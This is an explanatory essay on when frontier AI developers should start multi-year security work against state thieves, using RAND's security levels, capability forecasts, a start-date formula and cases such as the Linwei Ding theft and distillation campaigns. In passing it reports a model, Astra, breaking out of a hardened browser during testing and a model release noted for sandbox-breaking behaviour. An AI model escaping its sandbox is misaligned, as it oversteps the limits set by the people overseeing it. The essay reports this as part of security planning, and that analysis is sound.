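# When to pay for AI lab security if nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive

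## What has to be scheduled, and why it takes years

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable AI models of their day and have to guard them against theft. Ordinary criminals are a familiar problem for businesses, but guarding against the intelligence service of a major state is a much larger one. It requires specially designed buildings, security features in the computing hardware and stricter vetting of staff, which take years to put in place. A developer will need that protection once a hostile state could do great harm with a copy of its models, but nobody knows when that will be.

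The developer therefore has a security budget, a slow project and an uncertain deadline, and must decide when to start paying. A security measure's lead time is the time between deciding to start it and having it working. Its need date is the date by which it must be working. The latest sensible starting date is the need date minus the lead time.

Suppose the lead time is five years and a developer starts in October 2026, so the protection works from October 2031. If the need date turns out to be January 2033, the developer started fifteen months earlier than necessary and paid for equipment and restrictions it could have put off. If the need date is January 2029 instead, its most dangerous models are exposed for two years and nine months, and rushed spending may not shorten that period.

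### What a thief would take

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The usual reference on protecting them is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model is cheap, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one) for models of that period. Someone who copies the weights avoids the cost of training and can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

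Algorithmic insights are the methods and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train, such as a new architecture or a recipe for cleaning data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen insight doesn't give the thief a working model at once, but a thief with enough chips and engineers can apply it to every model it trains afterwards.

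Weights and insights need different defences, largely because they differ so much in size. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes. If the connection out of the servers that hold them were capped at, say, one megabit per second, a terabyte would take about three months to get through, which would give the defenders time to notice. A training trick written up in a few hundred words would get through in a fraction of a second, and an engineer could also memorise it and leave the building. Even for weights, the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

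For insights, the weak points are mostly people and everyday habits. Twenty specialists at a May 2025 workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ranked human intelligence as the top threat, which covers bribery, blackmail, planted job candidates and employees who talk too freely at conferences. The main defence is to divide knowledge so that fewer people hold all of it, which interferes with daily research more than a locked server does. A developer might therefore aim for different levels of protection for weights and insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that pursues level 4 for its weights and stays at level 2 for its insights because it judges the weights the more likely target.

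### Attackers and security levels

Those level numbers come from RAND's 2024 report, which sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, defined as the protection that would probably stop attackers in that class.

| Attackers | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Who they typically are | Matching level |
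|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
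| OC5 | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | SL5 |

State-level hardening means work intended to bring a developer to SL4 or SL5. A state backs an OC4 operation with legal cover and access to communications networks, and RAND says the top cyber nations can run more than a hundred of these operations a year. OC5 operations are rare. They draw on infrastructure that a state has developed over decades and on expertise years ahead of anything public. An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation and ten times the staff, so SL5 requires much more than a few additions to SL4. RAND is also more cautious about what SL5 can achieve. It says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers.

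The levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people (the report's conclusion gives 31), including national security officials, industry security specialists and senior staff of frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to get at model weights, nearly all with precedents in real attacks, and asked the experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. RAND then assigned each defensive measure to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the attack it blocks. Eight of the attacks were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against them.

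The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on fundamentals about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some believed that the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, and others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The list of SL5 measures is a considered guess at what would be enough, and it may change while work toward SL5 is under way.

### Quick measures and slow ones

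In the summary of its report, RAND (2024) listed eight urgent steps for frontier developers and judged that most were feasible within about a year, given priority. The ones that bear most directly on theft are these:

- move all copies of the weights onto a small number of monitored systems with controlled access;
- cut the number of people who have permission to access the weights;
- harden the interfaces through which staff and customers use a model, so that using it does not give anyone a way to copy it.

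The list also includes a programme against insider threats and tests by outside specialists who imitate real attackers. A company can do nearly all of this on its own authority with existing technology. RAND singled out confidential computing as harder. This technique uses hardware to protect data even while a processor is working on it, and in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for production use.

Measures that are quick to adopt can still be hard to agree on. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called a cut that large unnecessary or unworkable. But a company can settle an argument like that in a few meetings and reverse the decision later if it was wrong.

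The slow measures depend on things a company can't put in place just by deciding to, most clearly buildings. Under the SL5 benchmark, weights that aren't in production use stay on a heavily guarded network with no outside connection, and everyone's access is supervised. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a purpose-built site for running finished models at SL5, with strict partitions inside the system and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Features like these belong in the design of a site, so a developer that has already built its data centres differently will probably have to rebuild part of them or start elsewhere.

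Security features for accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, are slow to install for a different reason: some of them do not exist as products. In 2024, RAND recommended developing a device that would hold a model's weights and release only the model's answers. It would be modelled on the hardware security module, a sealed unit that holds a cryptographic key and uses it on request without revealing it. Until a manufacturer develops the device, AI developers cannot install it, however much money they have.

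Staff vetting can depend on the government. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include vetting to government standards at their two highest security levels, and they warn that some measures at those levels may be impossible without government help. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) called the US clearance process too slow for the AI industry. She also said that a very high proportion of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, some of them perhaps in posts that nobody else could fill. If she is right, a developer cannot simply use the existing system. Someone has to design a new procedure and agree it with the government before vetting can start, and the vetting itself takes time.

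RAND generally advises developers to make the measures at one level mature and effective before spending on the next, since cost and effort rise steeply from level to level. But if a developer needs to climb several levels in a short time, such as a few years, RAND advises it to identify the higher-level measures that cannot be hurried and start them alongside the lower-level work. If the remaining work on SL3 and SL4 takes three years and a new data centre takes four, doing them in parallel takes four years instead of seven.

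Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (2026) give milder advice. They recommend that organisations that think they may eventually need the highest security levels identify items with long lead times now, such as physical infrastructure, personnel security and supply chain verification, and plan for them, even if full implementation is years away. A plan for a secure building costs far less than the building, so a developer can justify paying for it at a much lower probability that the need date is near.

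### Estimates of the time to SL5

A common estimate is five years, sometimes credited to an interim report that RAND issued in 2023. In the final report of 2024, RAND wrote that developing and deploying the measures needed against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". Five years is only an example here, and the summary in which it appears has no range or breakdown by task. In the report's conclusion, RAND wrote only that some of the efforts may require years. RAND also held in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community, so part of the lead time is outside any developer's control.

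*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also puts the requirement at five years of research and development, along with massive investment. It uses RAND's security levels, so its matching figure is weak independent support.

Thiergart's talk contains two shorter numbers that are easy to misread. The first is a target. The SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that she co-leads, aims to give US developers the option of deploying SL5 within three years, and deployment itself would come after that. The second is her view of the need date, based on the threat. She said that the necessary rebuilding of infrastructure "needs to happen in one to two years" because she thought human-level AI might be less than two years away, and she mentioned AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress. A planner who enters this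 number as a lead time will conclude that there is no hurry, when she meant the opposite. In the same talk she said the effort was about three years late.

None of these numbers comes from a costed engineering plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a written specification now in its first revision, may shorten the design stage a little. For now, five years is a usable working figure, as long as the schedule allows for the work taking a couple of years more or less.

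### Where developers stand now

How much of this work remains depends on a developer's current level on RAND's scale, which developers do not publish. In May 2025 Thiergart gave her own estimate that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few very advanced ones might have started on SL4, and that some were much lower. The Effective Altruism Forum post puts most of them at SL2 to SL3.

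The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after April 2026, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. The evidence it cites in their favor comes from their own disclosures. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes one measure from the SL4 list, allowing only approved programs to run on a machine. The report also describes limits on how much data can leave the company's network.

On the negative side, the essay lists several lapses at Anthropic. In March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about the company's Mythos Preview model early, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview itself. The essay describes the group as using the model, not taking its weights. None of these incidents required the capabilities of an intelligence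 service. RAND's SL3 benchmark already requires suppliers to be as secure as the developer, and the levels are cumulative, so a company with a gap at SL3 does not reach SL4 by adopting a few SL4 measures. The lapses suggest that "roughly SL3" is generous for at least one leading developer, though outsiders hear about failures more readily than about controls that worked.

If SL3 is about right, nearly all the slow work remains. Anthropic's data limits are a small example. The company enforces them in its network, but the SL4 benchmark requires hardware to enforce them, because at that level RAND no longer trusts software to protect the most critical points. A developer can change a network setting in an afternoon, but to change the hardware it has to specify the equipment, buy it or have it made, and install it in data centres that are already running.

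## Turning capability forecasts into a date

Nobody can name the need date, but several groups publish timeline views, meaning probabilities for when a stated AI capability will arrive. A developer can turn one of these into a latest start date in four steps:

1. Choose the capability that would make theft by a hostile state intolerable.
2. Find, or write down, a probability distribution for its arrival.
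3. Estimate the lead time of the protection.
4. Decide how large a chance of being late is acceptable, and take the latest start that stays within it.

Call the arrival date T, the start date s, the lead time L and the accepted risk r. Work that begins at s ends at s + L, and it comes too late if the capability arrives before then. The developer should therefore start no later than the last date s for which

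P(T < s + L) ≤ r

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that dangerous AI will arrive by the end of 2029, 25% by the end of 2031 and 50% by the end of 2034. With a three-year lead time, a developer that accepts a 10% risk of being late has to start by the end of 2026, and one that accepts 25% can wait until the end of 2028. Subtracting three years from the median would mean starting at the end of 2031, with a 50% risk of being late. A cautious developer's start date therefore depends on the early part of the distribution, and a published median gives only indirect information about it.

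### Which capability starts the clock

The dangerous capabilities usually considered are cyber offence, help with biological weapons and automated AI research, and they may arrive years apart. Which one to base the date on depends on how much a thief would gain from stealing it. A state that can put a thousand people on one OC5 operation already has skilled hackers, so a stolen hacking model would mostly let it carry out more attacks, faster. A weaker state, or anyone the thief gave a copy to, would gain more. If the stolen model could automate AI research, the thief could use it to build its successor.

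The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes as its primary use case a developer close to fully automating its own AI research and development (AI R&D). At that stage, the standard argues, a model is worth more for the research it does inside the company than for what customers pay to use it. Other states would then have strong reasons to steal the model or sabotage the work.

If any one of several capabilities would make theft intolerable, T is the date the first of them arrives. Suppose one capability has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and another has a 30% chance. The chance that at least one arrives by then is 44% if the two are independent, but closer to 30% if they tend to arrive together because the same general progress drives both.

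Security is also needed before a product launch, because a thief can copy a model as soon as it exists. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it publicly on 7 April. If a forecast predicts when a capability will go on sale, security is therefore needed somewhat before that date.

### The same problem in cryptography

Cryptographers faced a similar scheduling problem. A large quantum computer would break the public-key encryption in common use, nobody knows when one will exist, and replacing the encryption takes years. *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015) argues that organisations need to replace their encryption before such a machine exists, and sooner still where information must stay confidential for a long time.

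Mosca's test compares three numbers. Let x be the years for which the information must stay secret, y the years that migration takes and z the years until the quantum computer arrives. If x + y > z, a migration that starts now will finish too late. Suppose records need ten years of secrecy, migration takes five years and a quantum computer is twelve years away. The organisation will still be sending records under the old encryption in year five, and those must stay secret until year fifteen. An eavesdropper who stores them can read them in year twelve, so the migration should have started three years ago.

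In AI security, y corresponds to the lead time and z to the wait for the dangerous capability. Mosca's inequality treats z as a single number, while the start-date rule uses a distribution and adds an accepted risk. The rule has no x, which here would be how long a stolen secret stays useful. For the weights of a model that is not yet dangerous, x may be small, because newer models soon overtake the stolen copy. For algorithmic insights it may be larger. If a training method stays useful to a thief for two years, its protection has to be working two years before T, because a method stolen during those years would still be useful at T. This can make the start date earlier.

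### What the published forecasts cover

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, of the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, forecast when an automated coder will arrive. They define its arrival as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was faster growth in models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

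An August update from AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly and added two new methods. The project's preferred method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of roughly May 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, close to what surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest, the date is late 2027. Another method extrapolates the leading company's revenue. All three methods give similar dates, but this is only mildly reassuring because the same people chose the inputs for all of them.

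Ryan Greenblatt's forecast is closer to the concern behind the SL5 standard. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he forecasts "AI R&D parity", the point at which firing everyone working on AI R&D would hurt the leading AI company less than going back to the AI of 2020. He gives parity a 30% chance by the end of 2028 and a median date of early 2031. He gives about a 26% chance by the end of 2028 to full automation, where firing those people would slow the work by only about 5%. He says his numbers are not very stable and that he had moved toward longer timelines within the previous week.

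The much later date comes from a survey of AI experts and practised forecasters in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel forecasts when most panellists will agree that such a system exists.

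| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | Unclear whether it allows for deliberate slowdowns |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 | Same |
| Brendan Halstead (AI Futures Project), August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
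| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | AI R&D parity | Median early 2031 | Mostly ignores aggressive policies to slow AI |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050 | It happens before 2100, to which the median expert gives 80% |

These forecasts therefore predict different events. A company could have an automated coder for years before any system outperformed nearly every professional in nearly every office job, so an expert could consistently accept both Kokotajlo's date for the coder and the panel's date for AGI. For a developer worried about automated research, the panel's AGI date is too late to use as the need date.

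AI Futures Project admitted in August that it had not made clear whether its forecasts allowed for government intervention, and that some of its authors had assumed there would be none. It now assumes that only technical limits slow progress. A planner who expects regulation or voluntary pauses should move the forecast dates later, but the forecasters do not say how much later.

Some evidence also suggests that the panel underestimates near-term progress. Its experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest time horizon that any model would reach at 80% reliability by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. This is one benchmark of software tasks, so it is more relevant to the automated coder than to AGI as the panel defines it.

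### A worked example

Suppose a developer whose designs are already well advanced starts in January 2027 and needs three years, rather than the working figure of five. The protection works from January 2030, and the question is how likely the capability is to arrive before then.

Most forecasters publish a median but not the whole distribution, so the planner has to assume a shape. The simplest assumption is that the capability, if it has not yet arrived, has the same chance of arriving in every year. The chance that it is still absent then halves every m years, where m is the number of years from January 2027 to the median. After L years that chance is 2^(−L/m), which gives

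P(late) = 1 − 2^(−L/m)

If the median forecast is mid-2028, m is 1.5 years. Over a three-year lead time, the chance that the capability is still absent halves twice, to 25%, so the chance of being late is 75%. The table shows the same calculation for the other medians and for lead times of one and five years.

| Median arrival | m | L = 1 year | L = 3 years | L = 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) | 1.5 | 37% | 75% | 90% |
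| Mid-2030 (Lifland) | 3.5 | 18% | 45% | 63% |
| 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 23 | 3% | 9% | 14% |

The one-year column is based on *Security Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, in which a top-priority government effort raises the protection of model weights from level 3 to level 5 in about twelve months. In that scenario, the effort follows China's theft of a leading American model. A developer cannot order such an effort, and should not plan on a lead time that becomes available only after the theft it wants to prevent.

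Solving the formula for the start date shows how late the developer can start. With a three-year lead time and an accepted risk of 10%, it should have started in March 2024 on Kokotajlo's median and in July 2024 on Lifland's. On the panel's median it can wait until mid-2027. At an accepted risk of 25%, the dates become August 2024, June 2025 and mid-2033. Accepting the higher risk therefore delays the start by six years on the panel's median, but by less than a year on the other two.

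If the date is in the past, even starting today would not meet the limit. Starting can still be worthwhile, because P(late) doesn't measure whether a developer is a week late or three years late. The average length of exposure is a better guide in this case. For the three-year project, it is about 17 months using Kokotajlo's median, nine months using Lifland's and seven weeks using the panel's. Each further month of delay adds P(late) times one month to that average, which is about three weeks when P(late) is 75% and less than three days when it is 9%.

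A planner who is unsure which forecaster to believe should average the probabilities of being late rather than the dates. If all three medians referred to the same event and deserved equal weight, the average chance of being late would be 43%. Applying the formula to the average of the three medians, which falls in 2036, would give only 20%. The results differ because the distant median makes the average date much later, even though the early forecasts still imply a large probability of arrival before 2030. Even a one-in-seven weight on Kokotajlo's forecast contributes more than 10 percentage points to the chance of being late.

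The results also change when the forecasters revise their forecasts. Using the medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland held before April 2026, the same three-year project had about a one-half and a one-third chance, respectively, of being late. A single quarterly update raised those chances to 75% and 45%.

### What the constant chance distorts

A constant yearly chance is a simplification, but some forecasters publish enough of their distribution to check the error it introduces. Greenblatt's forecast fits well, since a constant chance with his median of early 2031 implies about 29% by the end of 2028, and he gave 30%.

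Halstead's forecasts do not fit a constant yearly chance. He gave a 60% chance that the capability arrives by January 2030, which is exactly when the three-year project would finish, so on his forecast the project has a 60% chance of being late whatever the shape of the distribution. If the yearly chance were constant, the total would reach about 91% by January 2035, but he gave 80%. His forecasts imply a yearly chance of about a quarter until 2030 and roughly 13% afterwards. This distribution has a long right tail, so if the capability does not arrive soon, it may take much longer. One reason for such a tail, according to AI Futures Project, is that growth in computing power and research staff slows in later years.

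The panel's forecast is also more concentrated around its median than a constant chance would be. If AGI arrives before 2100, the experts give a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065. A constant chance with the same median would put those points at 2036 and 2073. The 2050 median also leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Including it lowers the chance of arrival by 2039 from 25% to roughly 20%. If that 20% is spread evenly over the years to 2039, the chance of finishing the three-year project too late is about 5%, not 9%. With a five-year lead time and a 10% limit on the chance of being late, the project has been overdue since mid-2025 under the simple formula, but can start as late as January 2028 under the corrected figure.

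For Kokotajlo's median, the error could be in either direction. A forecaster who was very confident that dangerous AI would arrive around mid-2028 would put the chance of arrival by January 2030 above 75%, while one who gave much later dates a substantial chance would put it below. Lifland's result is the most robust of the three because the project would finish only six months before his median, so the chance of arrival by then must be below 50%, but probably not far below.

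Long tails also make it unreliable to date a later milestone by adding a typical gap to the median for an earlier one. Greenblatt expects about 1.75 years between AI R&D parity and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, if parity comes before 2035, but his medians for the two milestones are about 3.5 years apart. A planner who needs a date for the later milestone should use a forecast of that milestone itself.

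### Need dates that may already have passed

At least one developer has declared its highest threshold for cyber offence crossed. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding, making Astra the first model OpenAI has placed at that level. OpenAI released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

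A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. In one test, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

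OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability, the level below Critical, in February 2026. A developer that started a three-year project in response would have had only about seven months before Critical arrived, and would finish in early 2029. In August OpenAI tightened the security measures it could change quickly, including encryption, protection of the weights and isolation of test environments, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

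OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release, but most of those it described deal with misuse by customers and unauthorised actions by the model. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around Astra's cyber restrictions, the model refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. A state running a stolen copy would face no account checks or monitoring and could try to train the refusals away. Whether September 2026 was a need date for SL5 is debatable, because the states that can mount OC5 operations would gain least from a hacking model. The case is stronger for SL4, because the attackers it is meant to stop include many less skilled intelligence agencies, which would gain more from such a model.

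Biological weapons are harder to judge. Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with making known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that a model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team can use it in place of the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy such a weapon. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and placed the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 at CB-1 too.

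It was already hard in June to tell whether a model had reached CB-2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card concluded that Mythos 5 had not, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic added that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if its safeguards were removed, and a thief would have the model without them. The company sells its strongest model in two versions, Fable and Mythos. The November releases share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports.

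Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but complained that nobody had said what result would have put the model at CB-2. In one exercise, graders estimated that expert teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

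He did dispute Anthropic's finding that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated AI R&D. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up such work inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate was for a different internal model, which he considered reasonably close in capability. Anthropic had also changed the wording of this threshold and the one for novel weapons, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026). A developer that ties its need date to a company threshold should therefore write down the wording it is using, because a later revision could move the date even if the models' capabilities haven't changed.

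Once the chosen capability has arrived, P(T < s + L) equals 1 for every start date, so no start date satisfies the rule. Every month of delay then adds a full month of exposure. The developer can still shorten the lead time or hold back the model, as OpenAI did with parts of Astra's development for several weeks.

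## Attackers who arrive before the dangerous capability

Under the start-date rule, protection is late only if the dangerous capability arrives before the protection is in place. This is too lenient for some assets, because a thief can steal them years earlier and still have a use for them when the capability arrives.

States start gathering intelligence on a technology when they expect it to matter, even if it isn't dangerous yet. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights a key lever in the AI competition between great powers, since better methods let a country do more with the chips it has. A state that cannot buy enough advanced chips therefore wants those methods now, whatever today's models can do.

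Stolen methods also help a state build the dangerous model itself. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods roughly triple effective computing power each year, meaning raw power adjusted for how efficiently the methods use it. The raw power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, so their effective power grows about fifteenfold. If a state's raw power is growing as fast as the frontier's, stealing a year's worth of methods that it would otherwise have had to discover brings its dangerous model forward by about five months. The theft saves a full year if export controls have frozen the state's supply of chips, because it could then progress only through better methods.

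An intruder who gets in early may also still have access when the developer trains its first dangerous model.

### The Google files

The best-documented case of theft is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software platform in its AI data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), alleges that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He copied text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

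The files described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. They ran to more than two thousand pages, according to trial evidence cited in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The trade secrets it lists don't include any model's weights, but a rival could still use this kind of knowledge to train any model it liked.

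Google restricted such files to staff who needed them for their work, logged file transfers and ran software to detect data leaving the network. It still took 19 months from the first upload to find out. In early December 2023 Google noticed a new batch of uploads. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Around 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own start-up. It searched his past activity only after that, and discovered the earlier uploads. Google might have had no reason to look if Ding had been more discreet. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree".

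In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding, while copying the files, knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, but not until late 2023. At trial Ding's lawyer argued that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*.

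Ding's theft convictions stand, he was sentenced to just under a year in prison, and he is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, as Hess reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026). The sanctions do not restore the espionage verdict.

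### The OpenAI forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Two unnamed people gave this account to the New York Times, whose article The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The article does not explain how OpenAI discovered the intrusion.

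OpenAI's executives told staff about the intrusion in April 2023 but did not tell the public, the FBI or other law enforcement. They believed the intruder was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign state. That belief rests on OpenAI's own inquiries, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

The same article includes a reason such a theft might matter later. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in 2024 that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful in someone else's hands, but added, "Could it accelerate something for a bad actor down the road? Maybe."

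### Copied outputs

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can distill those models too, without stealing weights or code, if it can collect enough answers.

Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models in breach of its terms. It counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It traced the accounts through internet addresses and technical data attached to requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which uses it to argue for export controls it already supported.

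In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named those three companies and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies date the campaigns from at least late 2024 and write that they took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which doesn't necessarily mean that the government ordered them.

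On 30 September OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The company found related activity across more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to Moonshot, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation. A later claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their newest models on GPT-6 Astra's outputs relies largely on anonymous sources, and no public technical record confirms it.

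A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents separately supports the view that the practice is widespread. The review, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, also explains that distillation is not illegal in itself and cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

State-level hardening would do little to stop this copying, because the copiers use the model as customers. The useful defences are identity checks, detection of suspicious patterns and limits on how much of a model's reasoning customers can see, all of which a developer can introduce quickly. Anthropic said early evidence showed that its newer safeguards cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%.

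### How much the cases prove

Nobody took a frontier model's weights in any of these cases. The Chinese theft of weights that Dean describes is part of a hypothetical scenario. Security professionals he polled at workshops largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, but that is a forecast, not evidence that such a theft has happened.

The cases also don't show a top-priority operation by a state. Ding was a single insider, which puts him in RAND's OC3. If OpenAI's executives were right about the hacker, the person who broke into the forum was probably at OC1 or OC2. The distillers were companies with a commercial motive. *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, in The Next Web, also distinguishes between a commercial recipient in China and the Chinese government in Ding's case.

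However, the lack of a proven state operation is only weak evidence that none has happened. Google needed 19 months to discover a thief who was advertising for investors, and the break-in at OpenAI stayed out of the news for more than a year. An intelligence service that spends years and hundreds of millions of dollars on an operation would try harder to hide it. These cases are a strong reason to defend insights against insiders and ordinary hackers today. How soon a developer needs SL5 depends much more on what a thief could do with each asset than on these cases.

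### Why insights are exposed before weights

A model's weights exist only once the developer has trained it, and the developer can then keep them on a few guarded servers. Researchers discover, debate and test the training method well before that, so a thief can steal the method before the weights exist.

By then the method usually exists in several places. A training recipe may be in code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who wrote it, and securing one copy doesn't protect the others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain insights, and the specialists they consulted rated approaches through people as highly feasible even for amateurs.

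Some of the most valuable ideas are small and easy to steal. Participants in the RAND workshop said that the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Dean estimates that around 1,000 people at a leading American developer have broad access to its insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. Some of them will leave for competitors, which is legal.

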